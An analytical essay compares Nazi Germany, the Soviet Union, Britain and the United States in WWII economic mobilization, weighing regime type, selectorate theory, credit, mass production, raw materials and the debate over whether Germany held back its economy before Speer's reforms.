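In a dictatorship, people who know that something is going wrong often have good reason to keep quiet. Soon after taking office, Speer sent factory heads a circular asking what they needed. He expected many replies but got none, and later learned that the managers were afraid of reprimands from the Gauleiters. One Gauleiter, Fritz Sauckel, once said that if the party had started by shooting a few factory heads, the others would have performed better. Speer thought that after years without any criticism of superiors, people no longer even noticed mistakes or duplicated work.

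Stalin's refusal to believe that Germany would attack in June 1941 is probably the most famous case of a dictator dismissing bad news. In *What Stalin Knew* (2005), the former CIA officer David Murphy traces how Soviet intelligence on the German build-up reached Stalin. Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, delivered unwelcome reports and lost his job in 1940. His successor, Filipp Golikov, passed on many warnings but described the most alarming ones as probable disinformation. Golikov had reason to be cautious, because Stalin's police had shot several earlier heads of military intelligence.

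This affected industry as well as the army. Early in June 1941 Stalin told the head of Moscow's city government to disband a commission on evacuating the capital and stop all talk of evacuation. Less than three weeks later he had to set up the Evacuation Council.

Democracies can also be badly surprised. Desch cites Israel, where intelligence failures nearly led to defeat in the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Good information doesn't always keep them out of costly wars either. Downes (2009) finds in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies* that Lyndon Johnson's senior officials knew that escalating the Vietnam War promised a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he thought that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme.

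Democracies may have a larger advantage in correcting production plans, because their officials risk at most their careers when they report bad news. In the autumn of 1942, economists at the War Production Board warned that the American military had planned more production for 1943 than the country could manage. The army's supply chief, General Brehon Somervell, wanted their paper hidden, as James Lacey recounts in *Keep from All Thoughtful Men* (2011). The economists persisted, and by the end of the year the military had cut its plans by about $13 billion. A Soviet economist who told a general in 1938 that his programme was impossible might have been charged with sabotage.

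The Soviet purges also removed people whom a mobilization would need. In 1937 and 1938 the police arrested factory managers and engineers as well as officers. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, worked in a prison design bureau. Soviet steel output hardly grew between 1937 and 1940, though arms output kept rising. The economist Barbara Katz argued in "Purges and Production" (1975) that the loss of experienced managers and engineers helped to slow industrial growth. But the second wave of rearmament began in the same years and took labour and materials from civilian industry, so it's hard to know how much of the slowdown the purges caused.

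Stalin could reverse a purge when he needed to, but he could not bring back the managers his police had shot. The police arrested Boris Vannikov, the armaments minister, about two weeks before the German invasion. In July Stalin asked him to write a memorandum from prison on how to organize wartime arms production, then released him and put him back to work. By February 1942 Vannikov was running the ammunition industry. Most democratic governments would have taken longer to correct such a mistake, but they would have been unlikely to make it in the first place.

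### Why leaders with many supporters might try harder

Selectorate theory gives a more general reason to expect democracies to mobilize more. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A president may need tens of millions of voters, and a dictator perhaps a few thousand officers and officials. In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) argue that democratic leaders shift more resources into a war than autocrats do, because leaders with large coalitions need successful policies to stay in office.

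A simple version gives the leader a fixed budget, as in a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Suppose the leader can either divide $R$ dollars among the $W$ members of the coalition or spend the money on weapons. The weapons raise the chance of winning the war by $p$, and victory is worth $v$ dollars to each member. Weapons are then the better way to please the coalition if:

$$p\,v > \frac{R}{W}$$

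The left side is what the weapons are worth to each member, and the right side is the private reward each member would get. Adding members makes each reward smaller but doesn't change how much each member benefits from victory.

Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion either on weapons that would raise the chance of victory by 20 percentage points or on payments to essential supporters. If each supporter values victory at $10,000, the weapons are worth $2,000 to each of them. A dictator with 1,000 essential supporters could give each of them $1 million instead, so he buys their loyalty and neglects the war. An elected leader who needs 10 million voters could give them only $100 each, so she buys the weapons. Weapons become the better choice once a leader needs more than 500,000 supporters.

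The result depends heavily on the assumption that a dictator's cronies care no more about winning than an ordinary voter does. If they expect to lose their estates or their lives in a defeat, each might value victory at $10 million. The weapons are then worth $2 million to each crony, twice the reward, so the dictator buys weapons too. Desch similarly points out that dictators who lose wars often end up in exile, in prison or dead, while the worst an elected leader usually faces is disgrace and the loss of office. There is therefore little reason to expect dictatorships and democracies to differ much in effort during a war for survival, like the one between Germany and the Soviet Union. The theory should work better for limited wars that a ruling group can lose and still stay in power.

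There are also doubts about the theory's logic. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, show that some of the theory's main predictions depend on modelling choices that its core assumptions don't justify. Without those choices, the theory doesn't clearly predict that leaders of more inclusive regimes will stay in office by providing public goods, which would include victory. They still think coalition size matters, and others continue to develop the theory. In a newer model, Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, find that supporters become more loyal the longer a leader stays in office, especially when the coalition is small. This suggests a long-established dictator has the least need to impress his supporters with a victory.

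Selectorate theory is hard to combine with Mason's account of Germany. Mason argues that Nazi leaders mobilized less because they feared millions of workers, while in the theory a leader who has to please millions of people mobilizes more. Both could be right, because the same people want to win the war and to keep their standard of living. Which they want more probably depends on whether they think the war is necessary. Most British voters thought it was after the fall of France in 1940, and they accepted strict rationing.

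Selectorate theory predicts how much effort a leader will put into a war, but not how soon that effort will begin. Before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt had a reason to go slowly because he depended on a very large coalition, much of which wanted to stay out of the war.

### Wealth and credit

Democracies may also have more to spend on war. Lake (1992) argues in *Powerful Pacifists* that state rent seeking, in which rulers use their power to extract more from society than their services are worth, is smallest in democracies because citizens can control the state relatively easily. Democracies should therefore have less distorted and richer economies.

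Desch replies that interest groups seek rents too, and that democracy gives them more opportunity. He also thinks that countries may become democratic because they are rich, instead of the other way round. And a government still has to turn wealth into military power. Desch cites a 1986 study by Jacek Kugler and William Domke, who found that politically capable governments of every type could mobilize vast resources under the stress of war. Even if Lake is right, his argument explains the size of American war production better than the speed of its growth.

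Credit has a more direct effect on speed, because a government that can borrow doesn't have to wait for tax revenue before ordering weapons. Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argued in 2003 that liberal states can borrow more cheaply because their lenders can punish a government that defaults. Lenders with allies in parliament can help to bring the government down, whereas a king or dictator can often stop paying without being punished, so lenders charge him more interest to cover the risk. A government that can afford $5 billion a year in interest can borrow $100 billion at 5 per cent, but only $50 billion at 10 per cent. Cheap credit also limits the damage a war does to the economy, because the government can spread the cost over many years instead of raising taxes sharply.

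Schultz and Weingast's main example is Britain's rivalry with France between 1689 and 1815, which they think Britain won partly because it could borrow more. Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, found that democracies in the bond market get better credit ratings than comparable autocracies. Easier borrowing should help most in long wars, yet according to *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025), democracies appear less likely to win the longer a war lasts. This suggests that credit isn't usually decisive, though it doesn't refute Schultz and Weingast, since a rivalry can include many short wars.

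Credit probably mattered less in the 1940s than in the 1700s, because neither Germany nor the Soviet Union relied on willing lenders. Rationing left Germans with little to buy, so they saved, and the government had the banks put those savings into its debt. The Soviet government pressed its workers to subscribe to state loans. Foreign purchases were different, because sellers abroad wanted gold or dollars, but Britain's long record as a borrower didn't help it much there. It had stopped paying its First World War debts to the United States in the 1930s, and American law barred loans to governments in default, so Britain had to pay cash for American weapons until Lend-Lease began in March 1941.

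## The case that industrial capacity and production methods matter more than regime type

Harrison compares the Soviet and German war economies and, after rejecting the other likely explanations, concludes that the Soviet Union mobilized its industry faster because its factories had learned to mass-produce weapons and German ones mostly had not. Dictatorship and access to credit don't explain the difference, because the two countries were much alike in both. On this view, any government can mobilize quickly if its country has enough industry and materials and its factories make a few designs in very large numbers.

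### What Harrison rules out

Soviet industry was not much larger than Germany's on the eve of the war. About 20 million people worked in Soviet industry, construction and transport, compared with 18.6 million in Germany. Most other Soviet workers were on farms.

Soviet workers also produced much less than German ones. Harrison has no direct measure of this, so he compares both with American workers. German factory workers produced about half as much as Americans. Two estimates put Soviet workers' output at 40 and 21 per cent of the American level, or about 80 and 40 per cent of the German level. Harrison sees no reason to be more optimistic than the lower figure. If it is right, Soviet industry produced less than half as much as German industry before the war. The fighting then widened the gap, since Germany captured factories in western Europe while the Soviet Union lost many of its own.

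Resources look like a weak explanation, because the Soviet Union could use little of its advantage quickly. It had nearly 50 times as much land as Germany, with rich minerals, and over four times as many farm workers who might have moved into factories. But many of the minerals were out of reach without new railways, and the workers were needed on the farms. Nearly three fifths of the Soviet workforce grew food, and people still ate worse than in Germany, where a quarter of the workforce farmed. Forced labour wasn't a Soviet advantage either. By 1944 Germany had 3.5 million foreigners and prisoners of war in arms production, a third of the workforce there. Of the 853,000 workers whom the Soviet government moved into the defence industry in 1942, only 68,000 were forced labourers.

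Harrison also finds the two countries similarly prepared, since both had armed heavily before the war and had unrealistic mobilization plans. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because the German plans left out most of manufacturing, while the Soviet plans covered individual factories. In later work, Harrison himself counts this detailed planning as a real gain, because it got people to act as soon as war broke out, even where the plan was unrealistic.

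Harrison's argument by elimination also depends on a complete list of explanations, and his leaves out urgency. From June 1941 the Soviet Union was fighting to survive, while Germany's leaders expected to win within months. Foreign aid is a less serious omission, since it added only about 5 per cent to Soviet resources in 1942, when output rose most. Harrison therefore also needs positive evidence for mass production, and he provides some.

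### Long runs of a few designs

Even at the start of 1944, German industry was trying to make several times as many types of most weapons as Soviet industry was.

| Types in production, 1944 | Germany, January | Germany, after Speer's reforms that year | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artillery | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Anti-tank guns | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Anti-aircraft guns | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Tanks and armoured vehicles | 18 | 7 | 6 |
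| Aircraft | 42 | 5 | 18 |

The German range was even wider if variants are counted. Harrison cites the historian Richard Overy, who found 425 aircraft models and variants in production at one point in the war, and 151 makes of lorry in the German army.

Most Soviet wartime aircraft came from a few very large production runs. Between 1941 and 1945, Soviet factories built about 143,000 aircraft of 23 models. Harrison counts each model at each factory as a separate run and finds 70 runs. The eight largest produced three fifths of all the aircraft, or about 11,000 each. One factory built 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft. The remaining 62 runs averaged only 900 aircraft.

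Long runs save labour for several reasons. A factory can afford a press or a jig that makes only one part if it will make that part 10,000 times. Managers can divide the work into simple steps and teach each one to a new recruit in days. They also stop the line less often to change tools. Since the 1930s, engineers have summarized these savings with a learning curve, in which each doubling of the total number built cuts the labour per unit by a roughly constant fraction $r$:

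$$h_n = h_1\, n^{\log_2(1-r)}$$

Here $h_1$ is the number of hours the first unit takes and $h_n$ is the number the $n$th takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first tank of any design takes 50,000 hours and that each doubling of the number built saves 20 per cent. A country wants 8,000 tanks and has 10,000 workers, each working 3,200 hours a year. If it builds 1,000 each of eight designs, the average tank takes about 7,900 hours and the whole order takes two years. If it builds 8,000 of one design, the average falls to about 4,100 hours and the order takes one year. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because workers apply some of what they learned on one design to the next.

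Soviet weapons took less labour and money to make as the war went on. A T-34 tank took 8,000 hours of work in 1941 and 3,700 in 1943, according to Harrison's book *Accounting for War*. By 1943 the average Soviet weapon cost three fifths of what it had in 1940. If the cause were fear or patriotism making everyone work harder, output per hour should have risen across industry. *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* (Harrison 1989) finds that it grew rapidly in munitions but may have fallen in civilian industry. This fits an explanation based on how the arms factories worked, but it isn't conclusive, because civilian factories had also lost materials and skilled workers to the war effort.

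The evidence on Germany is more mixed than the table suggests. Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, used the annual audits of seven German aircraft makers and found that the government had told the industry in 1938 to concentrate on a few types. Junkers and the other firms in one programme built some 14,000 Ju 88 bombers, nearly as many aircraft as the longest Soviet run, though they spread the work over many plants. German factories also built more than 30,000 Messerschmitt 109 fighters. A count of 42 types gives these two aircraft the same weight as one that Germany built by the dozen.

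Harrison's case looks stronger for tanks than for aircraft. The Soviet Union built about 50,000 T-34s during the war, and three giant factories produced two thirds of its tanks. Germany built fewer than 10,000 of its most common tank, the Panzer IV. Even for tanks, some of the causation may run the other way, because a government that orders 20,000 tanks a year makes long production runs possible.

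Long production runs also had a military disadvantage. The Soviet Union kept building the T-34 with a gun of the original calibre until early 1944, well after heavier German tanks had appeared, partly because changing it would have interrupted production.

### Policy, craft tradition and dictatorship

Overy blamed Germany's poor results on a rigid, bureaucratic command economy. Harrison disagrees, because the Soviet economy was at least as bureaucratic. In both countries the armed forces had great influence over what industry made. German officers wanted the latest technology, a specialized weapon for each task and a fine finish, and accepted smaller numbers in return. Soviet officers wanted large numbers of cheap, sturdy weapons that conscripts could use in mud and snow. Harrison concludes that this difference in demand lay in "policy, not system".

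On the supply side, he blames craft tradition. Skilled craftsmen liked to improve approved designs during production. Each improvement caused delays and meant that a ball from one factory might not fit a socket from another. The Nazi regime courted skilled workers and trained many of them. Towards the end of the war, engineering firms still had half a million apprentices, more than arms production needed, though this probably helped West Germany recover afterwards.

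The Soviet government, by contrast, set out to break the craft tradition. In 1929 and 1930 it destroyed most rural handicrafts. During the first Five-Year Plan, young factory workers attacked the habits of older craftsmen. The Stakhanov movement of 1935 and 1936, which celebrated workers who broke output records, renewed the attack, and Harrison counts the purges of 1937 and 1938 as a further stage. By 1940 the Soviet Union had 2.1 million workers in artisan industry, compared with Germany's 5.3 million.

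An elected government could hardly have treated its craftsmen and farmers this way, so the Soviet political system seems to have had something to do with Soviet mass production. Harrison's distinction between policy and system works for the generals' preferences in the 1940s, but less well for how the factories became able to meet them.

Dictatorship was not necessary for mass production. The United States developed it under elected governments, and the Soviet Union learned much of it from American firms. Albert Kahn's Detroit company designed the tractor factories at Stalingrad and Chelyabinsk, which later built tanks. Germany shows that dictatorship was not sufficient either. But American mass production grew out of a huge market for identical consumer goods such as cars. The Soviet Union had no such market in 1928, and coercion may have been the only way to develop mass production there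 within ten years. A country whose factories already mass-produce goods would not need coercion for that purpose.

The brutality also probably achieved less than it seems to have. Harrison (1990) argues in *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War* that the forced pace of industrialization was probably counterproductive even for war. Pressure for quick results was one reason so many new plants were built in the exposed west and south. The Soviet Union then fought its decisive battles with at most two thirds of its 1940 capital stock. A slower programme that put more factories further east might have left it with as much usable industry.

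In the same article, however, Harrison gives Stalin's personal rule some credit for the speed of 1941. Detailed plans were little use in the first months after the invasion. Instead, a few powerful men improvised, cut across departments and ruled by decree. Harrison thinks the economy would otherwise have adapted too slowly or not at all. The same men then took too much from civilian industry, and more orderly planning had to repair the damage. This is a significant concession to the view that dictatorship speeds mobilization. But it concerns an emergency of some months, and a democracy at war can also give a few people sweeping powers.

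### Why richer countries mobilized more

Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, compares countries in both world wars and finds that those with higher prewar income per head mobilized a larger share of their resources. One of his equations, covering 14 cases, predicts the share of national income a country shifted to the war in its first full year of fighting. Income per head, distance from the war, which war it was, and whether the country had a command economy together explain over four fifths of the variation. Doubling income per head adds about 19 percentage points to the predicted shift.

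Rich countries mobilize more successfully than poor ones mainly because of food. When a poor country's factories switch to weapons, they stop making the cloth and tools that peasants buy, so peasants sell less food, as happened in Russia in the First World War. A rich country has few peasants. Its farmers respond to higher prices by growing more, and its government has the clerks and telephones to run a rationing system. It can also survive more mistakes. In March 1942, American officers warned that shortages would leave tanks without guns and guns without sights, much as a German minister had complained in 1917 of half-finished factories with no coal. Such waste slowed the United States only slightly, but it helped to ruin Germany.

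The Soviet Union is the main exception. By Harrison's estimates, its command economy added about 32 percentage points to the shift, so a market economy would have needed roughly three times the Soviet Union's income per head to do as well. He attributes much of this to the collective farms, through which the state took 38 per cent of the grain harvest in 1940 and 47 per cent of a far smaller one in 1942 (Harrison 2008, *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*). In his 1990 article, he argued that a milder system of compulsory purchases could have worked.

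However, the Soviet Union in the Second World War is the only command economy in the data, so the 32 points include the effects of everything unusual about the country in 1942, such as Stalin's dictatorship and a German army deep inside its territory.

The equation doesn't include regime type, and the richest countries in it were democracies, so some of the apparent effect of income could be an effect of democracy. Germany helps separate the two because it was a dictatorship about as rich as Britain. Germany, Japan and Italy all lay close to the same line as Britain and the United States, which suggests that dictatorship itself made little difference to how much of its income a country could shift to war. But the equation measures spending, and two countries that spend the same share of their income can produce very different numbers of tanks.

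Central planning doesn't explain much of the pattern either. Harrison (*The economics of World War II*, 1998) points out that Japan's economy became highly centralized, yet Japan mobilized fully only when it was too late and then collapsed. The loss of imported coal, oil and other materials crippled both Japan and Italy, and administrative control could not replace these imports.

### Coal, steel, oil and food

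The historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that shortages of basic materials consistently limited German arms production, whatever Hitler and Göring ordered. The government rationed steel from 1937, and when it cut the army's share in 1939, ammunition production suffered. In 1938 Göring announced that the air force would grow fivefold, although Germany had neither the metal to build such a fleet nor the fuel to fly it.

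Conquering western Europe helped Germany less than one might expect. The region had plenty of factories, but it had run them partly on British coal and overseas oil, and its farms had relied on imported animal feed. The British blockade stopped these supplies. The shortages made each other worse. Hungry miners dug less coal, steelworks without enough coal made less steel, and arms factories got less of both. A better administrator could move steel from one programme to another but couldn't make up for all the missing coal and food.

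Tooze's argument explains why Germany could not match the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together, but it is a weaker explanation of why Germany fell behind the Soviet Union alone. In 1942 Germany made over three times as much steel as the Soviet Union but only a quarter as many tanks. This is partly because Germany also needed steel for submarines and synthetic fuel plants, but a gap that large suggests that Soviet factories got far more weapons out of each ton, as Harrison's account would predict.

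Some of Germany's shortages also had political causes. Britain depended on imported food and oil too, but it had allies and kept its sea routes open. Hitler chose to fight the countries that controlled most of the world's oil and shipping, and nobody in Germany could stop him.

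## Whether Germany held back its economy before 1942

For about twenty years after the war, the standard Western view was that Hitler deliberately kept arms production low until the winter of 1941 because he expected to win each campaign quickly. If that view is right, shortages of coal and steel explain little about German arms output in 1940 and 1941. It would also mean that output peaked late mainly because the order to mobilize came late, so the late peak would be poor evidence of how well a dictatorship carries out such an order.

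### The thesis of a limited war economy

The claim that Germany held back its economy before 1942 goes back to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an American inquiry into the effects of Allied bombing. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, questioned captured leaders and searched for records. They concluded that German industry was "incompletely mobilized" until the defeat outside Moscow. German arms output in 1940 and 1941 was generally below Britain's. Civilian consumption was high, much of industry worked only one shift a day, and fewer women went into industry than in the First World War. In September 1941, Hitler was so confident that he had beaten the Soviet Union that he ordered large cuts in war production.

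Arms output tripled under Speer, but the Survey's staff did not see this as a "testament to the efficiency of dictatorship", because so much of German industry had been available but unused before he took over.

Three later works developed the idea. The economist Nicholas Kaldor argued in a 1946 article that Germany had made no serious attempt to use its full potential for war. In *Germany's Economic Preparations for War* (1959), the economist Burton Klein described a prosperous civilian economy. The historian Alan Milward gave the thesis its best-known form in *The German Economy at War* (1965). He described a "Blitzkrieg economy" designed for short campaigns, so that the regime could fight while keeping civilian industry going. In his account, this changed only when the army stalled in the Soviet Union in 1942, and the economy was not ready for total war until 1944.

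These works are less independent than they look. As Abelshauser (1999) explains in *Kriegswirtschaft und Wirtschaftswunder*, Kaldor and Klein had both worked for the Survey, and Milward relied on its material. The Survey's economists turned to Rolf Wagenführ to interpret the German statistics, which he had compiled for Speer's planning office. Speer's staff had good reason to make the years before 1942 look slack. Their index of arms output covered only his time as minister, which hid significant growth between 1938 and 1940, as Budraß and colleagues point out.

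In June 1937, however, the US military attaché in Berlin wrote to Washington that Germany was organizing its entire economic life "on a war economy basis". Overy quotes the report in *The Nazi Economy*.

### Spending, workers and consumption

Overy, whose research did much to overturn the older thesis, summarizes the evidence in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020). Military spending took about 19 per cent of German national income in 1938-39, compared with 3 per cent in 1914. It rose from 17 billion marks in 1938-39 to 38 billion in 1939-40 and 56 billion in 1940-41. Soviet defence spending, according to another chapter of the same book, was 8 per cent of national output in 1937 and 17 per cent in 1940.

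A country at war has to pay and feed millions of soldiers, so its military budget can triple without its factories making three times as many weapons. The figures for workers are therefore better evidence than the spending figures that German industry had turned to war. In May 1939, before the war, 28 per cent of Germany's manufacturing workers were filling orders for the armed forces. By 1941 more than two thirds were, according to Overy's book *War and Economy in the Third Reich* (1994).

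German consumers cut back more than British ones in the years when Hitler was supposedly sparing them. Overy estimates that German consumption per head fell from an index of 100 in 1938 to about 82 in 1941 and 75 in 1942. In Britain it fell only to 87. The German government rationed food and household goods from 1939, and city families lived largely on bread and potatoes.

Götz Aly's work on plunder doesn't necessarily contradict this, because low taxes don't imply high consumption. According to Tooze, Aly calculated that ordinary Germans paid only 10 per cent of the cost of the war, businesses and richer Germans paid 20 per cent, and plunder covered the remaining 70. But a family that saves its wages because the shops are empty consumes no more than a family that has lost the same amount to taxes.

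Tooze blames the low output on shortages of materials and Overy does not, but they agree that Germany was trying hard. In *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, Tooze describes an arms drive unprecedented in peacetime and rejects the idea that it followed a coherent Blitzkrieg strategy like the one Milward described.

### Armament in depth and in breadth

Heavy spending on things other than weapons partly explains why Germany didn't have more weapons to show for its effort. German officers distinguished between armament in breadth, which meant buying weapons and equipping as many units as possible at once, and armament in depth, which meant building up what a long war would need. Depth included arms factories, machine tools, and the synthetic oil and rubber plants of the Four-Year Plan. General Thomas, of the high command's economic staff, complained that Germany had too little armament in depth, and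 those who believed Germany ran only a limited war economy often cited him.

A country that arms in depth, building arms factories as well as weapons, can look idle for years. Suppose two countries, Estia and Vestia, can each make 12 billion marks' worth of weapons a year, and each spends 12 billion a year on rearmament during three years of peace. Estia spends it all on weapons. Vestia spends half on weapons and half on new arms factories, which start production three years later. Each billion spent on factories adds half a billion marks' worth of weapons to Vestia's yearly capacity.

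When war breaks out, Estia has 36 billion marks' worth of weapons and Vestia only 18 billion. Anyone looking at the output figures would conclude that half of Vestia's arms industry had been idle. Both countries then run their factories at full capacity and stop building new ones. Estia makes 12 billion marks' worth of weapons a year. Vestia makes 15 billion in the first year of the war, 18 billion in the second and 21 billion in the third. After those three years each country has made 72 billion in total, but Vestia is now producing almost twice as much as Estia. (This is no help to Vestia if it has already lost.)

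In the late 1930s Germany was moving in Vestia's direction. Scherner (2012), in *'Armament in depth' or 'armament in breadth'?*, used newly discovered records to separate investment from weapons purchases, and found that purchases stagnated from 1937 to 1939 while investment in the munitions industries grew considerably. He considers this a sustainable kind of rearmament, suited to a longer war. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, had already identified an investment boom that began in 1936-37 and mainly served to broaden the industrial base for war. By 1939, according to Overy, war-related projects took two thirds of all industrial investment.

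Scherner also found that German officials had counted many weapons purchases as investment. Without these purchases, total investment was not unusually high by modern definitions. The money still went to the military, but the official totals overstate how much of it went into new buildings and machines.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern was deliberate. Göring's promise of a fivefold larger air force doesn't suggest patient planning for a long war. Steel rationing probably kept the armed forces from buying as much as they wanted. Germany had also accepted a delay in getting weapons while it invested, but Hitler invaded Poland before most of that investment could raise output.

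Some of the investment could never have produced weapons directly. Synthetic oil plants took a great deal of steel and many construction workers to build, and they made fuel of the sort that Britain imported by sea. Germany needed the fuel, but a comparison of tank and aircraft production leaves out the effort that went into making it.

### Women, consumer goods and single shifts

The Survey's observations about German industry were mostly accurate. Its staff saw that few women were entering the factories, that the factories were making plenty of consumer goods and that many machines stood idle at night. But they were wrong to treat this as proof that the regime wasn't trying to mobilize its economy.

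The Survey looked at how many women joined industry during the war. Few did, partly because so many already had jobs. Women made up 37.3 per cent of the German workforce in 1939, by Overy's figures, a higher share than Britain had until well into the war. Many of them worked on small family farms, and the country could not move them into factories without reducing food production, especially once the army had called up their husbands and sons. Germany still had some women in reserve, because state payments let many soldiers' wives stay out of paid work and the government was reluctant to conscript women. But this reserve was far smaller than the slow wartime increase suggests.

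The output of consumer goods fell by only about 5 per cent between 1939 and 1941, but this doesn't show that the government protected civilian consumption, because more of the work was going to military orders for goods such as clothes, boots, blankets and furniture. In Overy's figures, the share of workers in the consumer industries who were filling these orders rose from about 12 per cent in 1939 to 28 per cent in 1941. For every 100 items made in 1939, about 95 were made in 1941. If the goods were split in the same proportions as the workers, civilians got 88 of the 100 and about 68 of the 95, a fall of more than a fifth. This rough calculation agrees fairly well with Overy's estimate of total consumption, which also includes food and rent.

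Single-shift working in German factories is better evidence of a labour shortage than of low ambition. When a factory runs one shift, its machines stand idle for most of the day, but its workers may be fully occupied. Germany had plenty of machines. Salavrakos, in *A Re-assessment of the German Armaments Production during World War II*, puts machine-tool output at 195,000 to 200,000 a year from 1939 to 1941. A second shift would have needed more skilled operators and foremen, and many of the men who could have done this work were in the army.

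But it does suggest waste. A country that can't staff its existing machines at night gains little from building more of them until it finds more workers. The Survey also found that the average German working week was shorter than the British one. German leaders could probably have produced more in the factories they had in 1940 by building fewer new ones and moving skilled men into a second shift.

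Hitler's 1941 production cuts are the part of the older thesis that holds up best. He expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months, and that summer he decided to prioritize aircraft and submarines for use against Britain over production for the army. But this moved capacity from one service to another rather than back to civilian use. Schmider (2021), in *The Crisis of the German War Economy, 1940–1941*, describes large parts of the war economy as struggling by that autumn to meet even the army's current needs in Russia, let alone those of a planned large expansion of the air force. Planning such an expansion is hard to reconcile with the view that the regime was content with a limited war economy.

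### Why output was weak in 1940 and 1941

German arms output rose for about a year after the war began and then grew little in 1941, even though arms factories kept taking on workers. Figures that Harrison reproduces show that each worker produced less.

| Output per worker, 1939 = 100 | 1940 | 1941 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Munitions | 88 | 76 |
| Basic industry | 104 | 115 |
| Consumer industry | 116 | 133 |

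Output per munitions worker fell by about a quarter between 1939 and 1941. In the aircraft industry, according to Overy, the workforce grew by 50 per cent but the output of finished aircraft grew by only 15 per cent.

The problem seems to have been specific to arms production. Poor food, blackouts and low morale would have reduced output per worker in other industries too, but it rose there. Material shortages may have hit arms factories harder, because they used more steel and other metals, but the government also gave them priority for these.

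One likely cause is the start-up of new plants. An aircraft factory has to hire and train workers months before it finishes its first aircraft, and statisticians count those workers from the day they arrive. German firms were expanding quickly at the time. The aircraft makers whose audits Budraß and colleagues studied added a lot of plant and labour during the war. The researchers also cite heavy investment in arms production during 1940 and 1941, which they suggest could mean the regime was preparing for a long war from the start.

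However, the audits also show that output per worker in these firms rose before 1942 as people learned their jobs. Tooze also thinks productivity in war industry rose steadily from 1939. This conflicts with the falling averages that Harrison and Overy use. Both could be true if established firms with a settled design were improving while newer plants pulled the average down, but the audits cover only about half of one industry, so it's hard to be confident about this explanation. If the averages are badly wrong, much of the supposed failure of 1940 and 1941 didn't happen, and output was low mostly because it started from a small base.

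Changing priorities probably made the start-up problem worse. After the fall of France in June 1940, the regime favoured weapons for use against Britain. Within months it was expanding the army for the attack on the Soviet Union, and by the summer of 1941 it was again favouring aircraft and submarines. A factory that switches products has to retool and retrain its workers, and it may be left with parts for weapons no longer wanted. Some factories made one product only briefly. The aircraft maker Dornier, for example, built 219 Ju 88 bombers at Friedrichshafen between March and December 1940, and 467 at Wismar between January 1940 and September 1941. Both plants then left the Ju 88 programme, having made too few aircraft to gain much from experience.

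Conscription took away experienced workers at the same time. The armed forces grew from about 1.4 million men in the spring of 1939 to over 7 million two years later. Foreign workers and prisoners of war would later fill many of the gaps, but according to Harrison, only half a million of them were in German war production in 1941. Arms factories therefore depended heavily on people from civilian industry who had never made weapons. This could also help explain why consumer industry did so well, if it gave up many of its less productive workers or closed its worst factories.

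Overy puts more weight on German officers' preference for advanced weapons and their constant requests to modify them based on experience at the front. He blames these habits, together with poor planning and disorganized allocation of materials, for the gap between what Germany put into war production and what it got out.

His best argument is a comparison with Britain. Between 1939 and 1942, Britain outproduced Germany in almost every major class of weapon from a smaller economy, with less steel, coal and aluminium. It also cut civilian consumption by less. The comparison is a little unfair to Germany, which had a much larger army to keep in the field and was spending heavily on synthetic fuel. Even so, Germany probably used its resources poorly, since it put so much more into the war effort and made fewer weapons.

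Some loss of efficiency may be normal when a country rearms in a hurry. Output per hour across Soviet industry fell by about an eighth between 1939 and 1940, before the German invasion. Harrison notes that in both countries impatient governments squeezed civilians and pushed resources into industry despite growing shortages, though he doubts that anyone can establish whether the causes were the same. The Soviet fall is at least a reason not to blame Germany's loss of efficiency entirely on its officers or on Göring.

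### Decision lag or output lag

Most of Germany's delay came after the decision to mobilize, in turning resources into weapons. Hitler demanded an economy fit for war in 1936, more than five years before the defeat at Moscow, and the government then moved workers, investment and materials towards that goal on a scale that no democracy matched in peacetime. Part of the delay in producing weapons came from armament in depth. A government that knew when its war would start could have avoided some of it, and Hitler was in an unusually good position to know.

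The regime did make one important decision late. It did not plan for a long land war against the Soviet Union until the winter of 1941, so it had been cutting production of army weapons to make more aircraft and submarines just before the army needed those weapons most. With better information or less confidence, it might have changed these priorities by the summer of 1941. But that would have changed the mix of weapons much more than the total, because Germany had no large pool of idle factories and workers.

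This makes Germany awkward evidence for either side of the argument about dictatorship. The regime seems to have been good at reallocating resources, as defenders of central command would predict. But it did not reach high output early, although it had several years' start on Britain and could override almost any owner or worker. Under the older thesis, this could be explained by the regime not yet having tried, so it might still have been quick once it did. Without that explanation, the German case counts fairly strongly against the claim that a government able to command its factories will soon get large numbers of weapons out of them.

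## What changed in German war production under Speer

By the official index, German arms output more than tripled between February 1942, when Speer became minister, and July 1944, even as Allied bombing grew much heavier. Several historians now think most of this growth came from plants and production lines that Germany had started before Speer took over. Budraß and colleagues quote an earlier view from the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1946 called Speer's administration the "single great success" of the German war economy. If Kaldor was right, a dictatorship that had been bad at turning resources into weapons became good at it once one capable minister had the dictator's support, which would support part of the case for central command.

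### What the ministry did

Speer's best-known reform put industrialists in charge of war production. Each class of weapon, such as tanks or ammunition, had a main committee, and special committees under it dealt with single types. Bodies called rings did the same for materials and parts used in many weapons. Most chairmen were factory managers, often from the plant with the best methods. A committee could make firms share those methods, move machines and workers between plants, and send each order to the plants that could fill it most efficiently. It left managers free to run their own factories. In testimony reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, Speer dated the committees' control of the industries that used iron to the spring of 1942.

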